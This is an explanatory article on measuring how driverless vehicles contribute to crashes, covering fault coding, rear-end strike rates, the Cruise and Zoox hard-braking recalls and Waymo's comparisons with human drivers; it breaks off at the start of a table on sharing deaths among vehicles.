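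As Green points out, NHTSA warned in the same paper that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or "as the assignment of fault to the driver, vehicle, or environment". The coding allowed only one reason per crash. Suppose a driver takes a bend slightly too fast, hits a pool of water from a blocked drain and skids off the road. The critical reason would probably be the driver's speed. Clearing the drain might also have prevented the crash, but the drain wouldn't be counted in the 94% or the 2%.

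The figure also can't show how many crashes automation would prevent, because a computer that replaces a careless driver makes errors of its own. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reanalyzed crashes from the same survey. It estimated that driverless cars might prevent only about a third of the crashes if they saw better than people and never got drunk or tired but otherwise drove like people. To prevent most of the rest, designers would also have to make the cars more cautious, for example about speed.

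The NTSB has had trouble with this too. In a statement attached to the Tempe report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that driver-error crashes "typically exceed 90 percent of all crashes". The agency's Senate testimony on the same investigation directly linked the large majority of road deaths to human error. Jennifer Homendy, who also voted on the Tempe report, later became chair and in 2022 publicly urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure.

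### How to code contributing factors

Anyone who reviews a fleet's crashes can avoid the single-slot problem with a simple procedure:

1. **Separate the harms.** If there were two impacts, or an impact and a dragging, code each one.
2. **List the actors.** Include the road users, the driving software, any onboard or remote staff, the company, the regulator and whoever looks after the road.
3. **Test each factor.** Write down a specific act or omission, change it alone and ask whether the harm would have been absent, smaller or the same. Then try changing related factors together, since the braking rules in Tempe mattered mainly in combination. Don't count the mere fact that a vehicle was on the road.
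4. **Record every factor that passes**, with the evidence for it. Put legal fault in a separate column and leave it blank if nobody has ruled on it.

The third step uses the definition of a contributing factor from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. A factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, would probably have been less serious, or would probably have lacked another contributing factor. Under the last condition, a company's poor supervision counts if it made an operator's distraction more likely.

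Here is part of the Tempe crash coded this way:

| Actor | Factor | Effect of changing it alone | Legal finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looked away from the road | Harm probably absent or smaller | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Herzberg | Crossed in front of the car | Harm absent | None |
| Software | Held back braking for a second | Harm about the same | None |
| Software | Discarded her past positions at each new label | Unknown | None |
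| Uber | Switched off the Volvo's own braking system | Harm probably absent or much smaller | None |
| Uber | Took out the second operator | Unknown, perhaps absent | None |
| Arizona | Required no safety review | Unknown | None |
| City of Tempe | Laid decorative brick on the median that looked like a footpath | Unknown | None |

The last row isn't in the NTSB's causal statement. Investigators couldn't establish how Herzberg reached the median, but the city replaced the brick there with rocks after the crash, and a coder should record the brick as a possible factor.

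Two people should code each crash separately and compare their answers, because the third step takes judgment. It often depends on what another driver would have done, as in the 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo hit a child. Most crashes will also have far less evidence than the Tempe crash did. When coders have only a company's narrative, they will have to mark many entries "unknown", and they shouldn't change those to "no contribution" just because the other driver got the ticket.

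## Finding harms the system contributes to without being at fault

A search for at-fault crashes will miss many in which the system contributed to the harm. In a thought experiment by Koopman, a robotaxi brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, and drivers used to following other humans keep hitting it from behind. None of these crashes is the robotaxi's fault, but its total crash rate is twice that of human drivers. Koopman suggests that the people injured in the extra crashes should still count.

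In *The AV Blame Game* (2022), an earlier and simpler version, Koopman imagined a car that could prove in court that each of its crashes was someone else's fault. He called such a car "twice as dangerous" if it crashed twice as often as human drivers. That follows only if its crashes are as severe as those of human drivers. A car that had two dented bumpers in place of one side impact at 40 mph would crash twice as often but hurt fewer people.

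Koopman is right, though, about crashes of similar severity. Real crash records can be used to test whether other drivers rear-end driverless cars more often per mile than ordinary cars and, if so, whether the way driverless cars drive is part of the reason.

### Early test cars in California

In 2014 California began requiring companies to report crashes involving the automated cars they were testing, all of which then had a human at the wheel. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers the first 26 reports and concludes that the test car was not at fault in 22. About 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for ordinary cars. A test car ran into the vehicle ahead only once, while its human driver was in control.

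The share of crashes in which a car is hit from behind can rise without any increase in the number of such crashes, so the 62% is not enough to show that the test cars resembled Koopman's car. Suppose 30 of every 100 crashes an ordinary car has are rear-end crashes, and it is the car in front in about 15 of them. Suppose a test car is also hit from behind 15 times over the same distance, but has only 9 other crashes instead of 85. Rear-end strikes would then make up about 62% of its crashes, even though other drivers hit it from behind no more often than they hit an ordinary car. Favarò and colleagues favored this explanation, that the technology was preventing most other kinds of crash.

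To find these harms, researchers need crash rates per mile. A 2015 University of Michigan study tried to compare them. According to Fortune (2015), it found that self-driving test cars were never to blame for their crashes but were rear-ended 50% more often than ordinary cars. The study had only 11 crashes to analyze. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, adds that it counted even harmless bumps for the test cars, while the figures for human drivers covered only crashes serious enough for a police report.

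Goodall avoided this problem by using data from a study that recorded even minor bumps, with cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. Other drivers hit the California test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the volunteers. Location explains part of the gap, because the test cars drove mostly in busy places. In business and industrial areas, the volunteers' rate was 7.6.

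Goodall then separated cars that were moving when hit from cars that had stopped. The table's Waymo and Cruise rows are rough estimates based on Goodall's totals for each company.

| Struck from behind, per million miles | While moving | While stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.9 | 0 |
| All California test cars | 8.4 | 8.9 |
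| Waymo (mostly suburban) | about 2 | about 8 |
| Cruise (mostly downtown San Francisco) | about 31 | about 13 |

Since the test cars as a group stood out only when stopped, Goodall concluded that where and when they stopped was a more likely cause than how hard they braked. That fits Waymo well but Cruise less well, because most of Cruise's excess came while its cars were moving. Downtown San Francisco may be harder to drive in than the urban areas where the volunteers drove, and the urban figures rest on only about five crashes. The split between stopped and moving cars is also imperfect, since a car that brakes hard to a halt and is hit a second later counts as stopped.

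In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) looked at 12 early crashes and found the test car at fault in one. They thought the underlying cause of most of the rest was that the other driver had expected the car to behave differently. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a right turn on red may be looking left for traffic when it stops.

The first half of the thought experiment was roughly true of these cars, but the second half probably wasn't. Goodall's review includes an earlier comparison by Teoh and Kidd, in which other drivers hit Google's cars from behind 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 for human drivers. But Google's cars had only 9.7 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 27.6 for human drivers. The human figures included too many young and old drivers, who crash more, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly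 three to one.

### Waymo's recent record

The excess of rear-end strikes doesn't appear in Waymo's later driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues compared crashes over about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024, with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same regions. They counted two-vehicle rear-end crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

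| | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | about 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | about 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

A ratio of 0.60 means other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. With only 13 crashes, the true figure could be anything from a 65% reduction to no reduction. But a doubling of the rate, as in Koopman's example, would be very hard to reconcile with these data.

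Waymo publishes larger numbers on its safety data page, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. They include every injury crash in which another road user or object made contact with a moving or stopped Waymo, whoever was at fault. (The page leaves out cars in valid parking spaces.)

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
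| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers do, but these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of human drivers'. Someone who looked only at shares, as in 2017, might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are more prone to rear-end crashes.

The 48% reduction, though, combines crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which its driver can nearly always prevent, with crashes in which the car behind hits it. Among human drivers, each kind accounts for about half of the 169 crashes, or about 85. If Waymo hits the car ahead 9% as often as humans do, as in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 8 of its 88 crashes are of that kind. In the other 80, the car behind hit the Waymo, and 80 is barely below the 85 expected. Most of the 48% would then come from Waymo hitting the car ahead less often,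 with almost no reduction in how often others hit Waymo.

This estimate is rough because the 9% comes from only two crashes. If the true figure were 37%, the top of the interval, the 80 would fall to about 57, a reduction of a third. But the injury count may also make Waymo look safer than it is, because its cars often drive empty and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Airbag deployments avoid this problem, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 57 expected. By the same arithmetic, someone hit the Waymo in about 31 of these crashes, compared with 28 or 29 expected.

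We would expect a car that brakes normally to be hit from behind about as often as a human-driven car, because it can't control who is behind it. So the smaller reduction isn't evidence that Waymo's cars provoke crashes, but it doesn't rule this out either. A fleet could provoke some strikes by stopping oddly and avoid about as many by leaving more room ahead and slowing down earlier, and its total would still be similar to that of human drivers.

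Some of Waymo's rear-end crashes may also result from the same driving behavior that reduces its crashes at intersections. Stopping for a yellow light makes a car less likely to meet cross traffic but more likely to surprise the driver behind. If so, people as a whole still benefited, since 389 fewer injury crashes at intersections far outweigh the front-to-rear crashes. Waymo might be able to keep that benefit with fewer rear-end crashes, for instance by having its cars brake earlier and more gently. The totals don't show how many of the 88 crashes this would have prevented.

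### Judging contribution crash by crash

Teoh and colleagues also read individual reports of 159 crashes that people might have reported to the police. The crashes came from all companies running Level 4 vehicles, with or without a human aboard. For each crash, they judged whether the automated vehicle was the "primary contributor", and at least two of the three authors had to agree. They answered yes for 14 crashes and maybe for nine, together 14% of the total.

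The automated vehicle was also the striking vehicle in 22 crashes. The two totals are nearly the same, but they don't cover the same crashes:

| Type of crash | Total | Automated vehicle did the striking | Automated vehicle possibly the primary contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| Angle | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Involving a cyclist | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All 159 | 159 | 22 | 23 |

In at least four of the front-to-rear crashes, someone else ran into the automated vehicle, but the researchers still thought the automated vehicle might have been the main contributor. A fault label is most likely to hide crashes like these. In angle crashes, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle more often than it was a possible main contributor. Counting who hit whom is therefore a poor substitute for judging contribution.

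The researchers based these judgments on narratives written by the companies, which tend to play down their own part. Counting only primary contributors also leaves out smaller contributions. If a taxi brakes for steam while a driver follows far too closely, a coder might well name the follower as the primary contributor, and the count would omit the braking. The 23 crashes are best treated as cases worth investigating.

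### Quasi-induced exposure

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate how often per mile their cars strike others. Quasi-induced exposure gets round this by using the vehicles that other drivers hit as a stand-in for miles driven. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Take a set of rear-end crashes, each with one striking and one struck vehicle.
2. Assume that careless drivers hit whoever happens to be in front of them. A group that drives twice as many miles will then be hit twice as often.
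3. Count how often the group's vehicles struck someone, and how often someone struck them.
4. Divide the first count by the second.

If the group strikes others at a rate of *s* per mile, gets struck at a rate of *r* per mile and drives *m* miles, then

*ratio = (s × m) / (r × m) = s / r*

Miles driven cancel out of the ratio, so it can be calculated even though the company keeps its mileage secret. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash between two of them adds one to the count of drivers who hit another car and one to the count of drivers who were hit.

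Jang applied the method to driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. To avoid the companies' framing, Jang used the reports' contact fields instead of the narratives. For every 100 times another vehicle ran into a driverless one, a driverless one ran into another vehicle about 12 times, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23).

Everything depends on the second step. If a car's driving provokes strikes, *r* goes up and the ratio goes down, so the car appears to drive better. Here are three made-up drivers over the same distance:

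| | Strikes others | Gets struck | Total crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Careful robotaxi | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Robotaxi that brakes for no reason | 5 | 25 | 30 | 0.2 |

The two robotaxis get the same score on this measure, though one has five times as many crashes as the other. Koopman's car would score very well.

Jang acknowledges the problem and looks for signs of it. Driverless vehicles were stationary at impact much more often than human-driven ones in sideswipes and some junction crashes, but less often in rear-end crashes (52% against 65%). Jang infers that the data don't show the bias in rear-end crashes. This check is weak because a car that brakes abruptly is often still moving when the driver behind hits it. Crashes provoked by abrupt braking could therefore lower the stationary share, which would be consistent with Jang's rear-end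 result, although that difference may be due to chance.

Crash rates per mile are a better check where a company publishes its mileage. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars struck others twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's. Their mileage data suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars no more often than they hit human drivers, and perhaps less often. So Waymo's ratio is low because its cars rarely hit anyone, not because they are hit unusually often.

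Other companies can't be checked this way. Without Waymo, Jang's ratio is 0.143, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45, and most of the remaining driverless crashes are Cruise's. Cruise's low ratio could mean that its cars drove carefully, that they provoked others into hitting them, or both, and there is good evidence that they provoked some of the crashes.

### The hard-braking investigations

That evidence comes from NHTSA's defect investigations into sudden braking by both Cruise and Zoox.

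The Zoox case began in May 2024 after two rear-end collisions that, according to Claims Journal (2025), injured motorcyclists. In a letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA explained that the risk was greatest for people behind the vehicle, who could not reasonably anticipate the braking. The agency defined the incidents it wanted by movement alone, as those in which a Zoox braked rapidly for a road user beside or behind it (one whose front end was not ahead of the Zoox's) and then came into contact with any road user.

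The letter shows what a proper search for contribution requires. NHTSA asked Zoox for:

- its miles driven with the software on, by month and area
- the number of times the software braked harder than 0.4 g (about 3.9 m/s²)
- video and logs from the 30 seconds before each incident
- the path the software predicted for each road user that influenced the braking, and how confident it was
- the causal and contributing factors

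All four collisions that NHTSA traced partly to Zoox's braking involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. One of the four was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so no review of the public crash reports could have found it.

The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of what triggered the braking: a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, and a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind. Braking is about the worst thing the car could do in the second case. Zoox updated the software in all its affected driverless vehicles by November 7, 2024, and recalled 258 vehicles the following March. NHTSA has closed the case.

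In the larger Cruise investigation, which opened in December 2022, NHTSA analyzed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software had braked hard. It concluded that the cars had contributed to 10 reported crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. The recall text, quoted in GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024), describes errors similar to Zoox's. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, or its sensors could lose precision because the follower was so near.

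Cruise had already improved the software and demonstrated the update to officials in early 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that NHTSA still asked for a recall that July. Cruise disputed the need for a recall but agreed to one to end the investigation, according to The Washington Times (2024). The August recall covered all 1,194 of its robotaxis (ABC News, *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*).

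Ten crashes in 7,632 hard stops is about one in 760. NHTSA selected the stops by how hard the car braked, whether or not it had good reason, so some of them probably prevented crashes. A count of hard stops is therefore useful as a warning but is a poor measure of harm. Unneeded braking doesn't always lead to a recall. NHTSA closed an investigation into sudden slowing by Tesla's driver-assistance system, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

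In both the Zoox and Cruise cases, other people ran into vehicles that had helped cause the crashes, and the companies could fix the problem with a software update. NHTSA published no crash rate for either fleet, so the cases are not evidence that either one crashed more often than human drivers.

An outsider without the logs can do a weaker version of the same search:

1. Collect every report in which another road user hit the driverless vehicle from behind, and every report of a crash without contact. Ignore who got the ticket.
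2. Set aside crashes in which the vehicle had been standing for some time for an obvious reason, such as a red light.
3. For the rest, write down what the vehicle slowed or stopped for. If the narrative doesn't give a reason, mark it "unknown".
4. Look for repeats, such as several motorcyclists, the same kind of junction or the same software version.

The fourth step matters most, because two similar crashes together led NHTSA to investigate Zoox. The June 2025 reporting change made the search harder by excluding many low-damage strikes, which are the most likely early signs of a braking problem.

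### Harm without contact

Suppose a robotaxi stops suddenly in a traffic lane, and a van swerves round it without touching it and hits a cyclist. The Standing General Order covers crashes like this, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves them out. Waymo explains that police databases don't list untouched vehicles, so including these crashes for Waymo alone would make its rate look too high.

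That is a fair reason, and it keeps the comparison consistent. But it also means the comparison can't show whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do. Elsewhere on the page, Waymo answers a question about the danger of its cars stopping unexpectedly by saying that the analysis includes all crashes involving them. The analysis does include crashes in which somebody hits the stopped car, but not those in which somebody swerves to miss it and hits someone else.

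An analyst can at least count the no-contact reports separately and publish the count next to the main rate. The count will probably be too low, because the company has to notice the crash, which may happen behind its car or after it has driven on, and then somebody has to connect the crash to the car. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, since a driver whose sudden stop makes two other cars collide may never know about it.

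Harms from blocked roads are even harder to find, because there may be no crash. NHTSA (2022) opened its Cruise investigation to look at cars that braked too hard and cars that stopped and got stuck. San Francisco's transport agencies had compiled reports of the stuck cars. NHTSA wrote that both problems turned the cars into "unexpected roadway obstacles". It eventually found that none of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. It thought the risk depended heavily on where the car was and whether other drivers could see it, which Cruise's automatic hazard lights helped with.

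A review limited to crashes and injuries at the scene can easily miss the harm from a blocked ambulance. If a stuck robotaxi delays an ambulance for four minutes on the way to a cardiac arrest, the patient may be a mile away, and there is no collision to report or for an insurer to assess. The evidence would be in the ambulance service's dispatch records and the car's own log of where it stood and for how long. Even with both, a doctor would have to judge whether the four minutes changed the outcome, and in many cases wouldn't be able to tell.

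Human drivers also block ambulances when they double-park or freeze at the sound of a siren, so a fair comparison would need the same records for them. A city could start by asking ambulance and fire crews to log every vehicle that delays them, whether it had a driver, and how many minutes they lost.

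## Comparing harm with human drivers, whoever was at fault

Individual crash reports can show that a driverless fleet contributed to some harm. To find out whether the fleet does more harm overall than human drivers would, researchers compare the crash rates of the two groups, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

There are two main comparisons of this kind. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The two analyses differ at several steps, so each is a useful check on the other.

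### Choosing an outcome

Deaths and serious injuries matter most but are rare, so a fleet must drive a great many miles before its record can be reliably compared with that of human drivers. Minor crashes are common, but human drivers often don't report them. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo counts crashes with any injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a "serious injury or worse", meaning that the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

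Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It groups deaths with serious injuries because a system that often killed people but rarely injured them would look safe if only injuries were counted.

### Matching roads and places

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo also leaves freeways out of its own comparison because it still has few miles on them.

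The choice of area can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland. Those drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes, but without it Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6.

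Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo adjusts the county's crash rates by dividing the map into cells and weighting each cell by how much the company's cars drive there. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where a taxi fleet gets much of its business.

This weighting is sensible, but it affects the result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give about 76% fewer. Comparing Waymo's own San Francisco injury rate (0.67) with the regional benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, gives a reduction of about 64%.

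### Correcting for crashes that nobody reports

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact that did damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. By contrast, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of their injury crashes, go unreported.

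Ignoring this difference would reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the IIHS sample, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo would look 83% worse.

Waymo's solution is to raise the human figure. If 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, then

*true rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)*

which multiplies the reported rate by 1.47. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons a little harder on its cars.

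Teoh and colleagues lowered the robotaxi figure instead by applying their reasonable-person test to the crash narratives and ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of the 372 crashes, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and kept all 64.

These judgments are subjective, so the researchers checked them against signs of police involvement in the reports. Across all companies, police were involved in 68% of the "reportable" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues took this to mean that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes against the robotaxis. But they had rejected so many crashes that even 16% of them is a large number. The percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, compared with the 159 the researchers kept.

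If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, its count rises from 64 to about 83, and the reduction falls from 68% to 59%. That is probably too low, since people may be quicker to call the police when the other car has no driver to swap details with.

### Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes

Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Suppose a robotaxi also goes 100 miles and then hits another car. It has done as well as each human driver, but it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

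The benchmark therefore has to count crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, drivers nationwide covered 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The often-quoted human average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, since it is close to the figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would match Aurora's clean record of 440,000 miles about 41% of the time. If each crashed vehicle is counted separately, the chance falls to 23%, which makes Aurora's record somewhat better evidence, though still weak.

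### Computing the rate ratio

The last step is to divide one rate by the other:

*rate ratio = (64 / 50.0) / 4.06 = 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32*

Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes, about 139 more than Waymo had.

A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

*rate ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))*

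where *a* and *b* are the numbers of crashes on each side. Here *a* is 64 and *b* is about 900,000, so the square root is 0.125 and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published one. The reduction is therefore somewhere between 60% and 75%, if the coding and the benchmark are right. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so adding more human miles would barely narrow it.

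| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so by the same formula Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to four times it. The overall human rate also gives San Francisco less weight than its share of Waymo's miles, but weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles only changes the 68% to 67%.

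### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's larger comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |

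Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, and those that injured cyclists were down 86%. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes.

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Five more crashes would still leave an 86% reduction.

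Waymo doesn't publish fault data alongside these results. It says this is because its analysis includes every collision regardless of fault, and because fault "in causing or contributing to a collision is a legal determination". It refers readers to its studies of insurance claims instead. The legal point is a good reason for Waymo not to declare itself blameless, but a less convincing reason not to report whether its cars contributed to a collision. NHTSA judged contribution in the Zoox case without ruling on liability, and Waymo's engineers could publish the same kind of finding about their own cars.

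### Empty cars

Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Twenty-five of the 31 crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 involving cars with passengers.

Jang found that someone was hurt in 14% of driverless crashes when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

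Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and points to its count of airbag crashes, which empty cars don't distort. This is a strong reply, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. As a rough test, suppose every Waymo had been occupied and the share of its crashes with an injury had risen from Jang's overall 28% to 44%. Waymo's injury rate would rise to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction in injuries would fall from 82% to 72%.

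It isn't obvious that this effect should be removed. Fewer people in cars means fewer people hurt, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this can be a real benefit unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. Waymo says robotaxis would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cancel the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is too low, because at 18% of the human crash rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes went up.

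This comparison only works for robotaxi trips that replace car journeys. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, there is no human-driven car trip to subtract, and the robotaxi's crashes are mostly extra. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, expects self-driving cars to increase driving for reasons like this. He quotes Koopman's view that "civilized countries" look at deaths per head of population, which would include deaths from the extra trips.

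### Who supplies the numbers

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, pointing to the crash and location data it publishes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* adds that outsiders could use those data to check Waymo's results but had largely not done so. The IIHS study has since partly filled that gap.

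But the IIHS researchers still had to take the mileage from Waymo. If the company overstated it, its crash rate would look too low. However, 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, so a 10% error would hardly matter.

A bigger problem is that other companies publish too little mileage data for a comparison. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company report it, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, Waymo supports stronger reporting rules. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage voluntarily, so Waymo's 82% shouldn't be taken as typical of robotaxis.

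Even for Waymo, the results don't cover every city. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left out Atlanta and Mountain View because it had driven too few miles there. It removed both the miles and the crashes, so the exclusion didn't make the overall rate look better, but the rate is least informative about places where Waymo has just started operating.

Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman suggested to Zipper that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a bad one could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo says it tests every major release and that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Splitting them does weaken the statistics on deaths, but Waymo now drives millions of miles a week. In 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have three or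 four. A few weeks of driving should therefore show whether a new release is much worse than the last one.

### Slow streets

Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so comparing it with ordinary human driving was "not apples to apples". Removing freeways from the human figures addresses part of this objection, but many fast roads aren't freeways. In the IIHS data, at least 20% of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers'.

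This could push the overall crash rate either way, because city streets have more junctions and parked cars per mile. It probably makes human crashes more severe on average, so it is a stronger objection to the results for serious injuries than to those for minor crashes. Waymo's map cells help, but they don't distinguish a fast road from a side street in the same cell.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data don't record the hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than humans do, both comparisons understate Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

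### Which human drivers?

Both benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, distracted or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating these benchmarks doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", since people can drive better than they do on average. Waymo responds that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired, which rules out calculating a reliable rate for sober drivers alone.

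If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo would have 64% fewer than they do. They would match Waymo only if their rate were 18% of the average.

The right benchmark depends on who would otherwise be driving. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, it might be the existing taxi drivers. In the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, Miller quotes a report by Impact NYC which concluded that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller says the claim is wrong.

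Comparing fleets in different cities can be misleading. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the same driver could look about four times as dangerous in San Francisco.

### Sharing a death among the vehicles in a crash

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare, because Waymo's cars have been in so few fatal crashes and several vehicles were usually involved. Suppose one car from each of three fleets is in a crash that kills one person. If every fleet records a whole death, their records add up to three. Koopman therefore divides the death among the vehicles:

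*fleet's share = deaths × (fleet's vehicles in the crash / all vehicles in the crash)*

Each fleet gets 0.33 of a death, whoever was to blame. Koopman argues that only this method makes a fleet's figure consistent with the usual rate, total deaths divided by total miles.

In 2025 he put Waymo's tally at 0.47 deaths, from two crashes. In San Francisco that January, NBC Bay Area reported, a speeding vehicle hit six others at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. In Tempe that September, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the motorcyclist.

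A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) and *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) both describe a vehicle hitting a man and throwing him into a Waymo. Koopman's method counts only the vehicles involved, so Waymo's share of this death is half.

| Crash | Vehicles | Waymo's share | Running total |
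|---|---|---|---|
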